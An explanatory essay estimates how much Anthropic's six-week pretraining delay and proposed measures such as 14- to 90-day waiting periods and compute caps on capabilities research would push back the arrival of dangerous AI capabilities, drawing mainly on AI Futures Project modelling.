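Anthropic's decision to postpone training its next model is a small test of how much a deliberate delay moves the dates. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed the decision on 30 November 2026 (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Anthropic moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

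The AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the delay would be slightly longer, but there are several reasons to expect it to be far shorter than six weeks.

First, Anthropic postponed one training run, but its staff can still test ideas and improve existing models. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become a Superhuman AI Researcher through other kinds of training.

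Second, researchers can keep using their best existing model, so they lose only the extra help the new one would have given them. If the new model would have made research 7% faster, going without it for 42 days sets research back by about three days.

Third, the training run that starts in January instead of November can use what Anthropic learned in the meantime, and perhaps more chips. The resulting model may be better, which would make up for some of the lost time.

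The delay also happens only once. Later models arrive slightly late, but nothing keeps adding to the delay.

The estimate depends heavily on how much the next model would have sped up research. If it would have made research 50% faster, the same calculation gives a loss of three weeks. A jump that large would be unusual, but OpenAI's recent pretraining results make large jumps harder to dismiss.

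Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could erase much of Anthropic's lead over a rival, even if it hardly changes when the first dangerous system arrives.

### Restrictions that would move the dates further

Amodei has also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. The delays accumulate because the wait applies to every new model. When a model starts helping with research later, its successor is delayed, and the successor then has to wait too.

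The AI Futures Project has also proposed capping the share of a company's compute that can go to research on more capable AI. The estimates for these policies all come from the AI Futures Project or its model:

| Restriction | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 4 weeks for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
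| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5–5 months for Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | about a year for the intelligence explosion |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, similarly estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so this is not independent support. They think the delay from the proposal would be much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

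A cap has a larger effect because it takes chips away from the whole research process at once. The company can run fewer experiments, fewer AI researchers and smaller training runs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% for customers. Its milder example of a reallocation cuts capabilities research to 19%, raises the customers' share to 51%, and moves most of the rest to safeguards and other research.

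Going from 64% to the proposed 15% would reduce research compute by a factor of 4.3. When compute grows 3.3-fold a year, that equals about 15 months of growth, so a delay of about a year is plausible. By Greenblatt's formula, losing experiment compute alone would roughly halve the speed of software progress. Losing AI researchers would slow it further.

A fixed-percentage cap weakens over time, because 15% of a growing total also grows. After about 15 months, the company would have as much research compute as it had before the cap, though still far less than it would have had without one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) therefore favours combining a cap, which slows research immediately, with waiting periods, which have more effect in the long run.

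Moving chips into safety research delays AI only if those chips come from capabilities research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Taking the chips from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged. IFP, a US policy institute, proposes moving resources away from automated AI research only once that research passes a threshold for severe risk. This rule would not affect the dates until then.

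All these restrictions leave companies with something they can use to catch up later. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) would let training continue during a waiting period, because blocking it lets unused algorithmic improvements build up. A company under a compute cap still has all its chips, and Larsen and colleagues warn that if the cap ended, the company could move them back to research and progress would speed up sharply.
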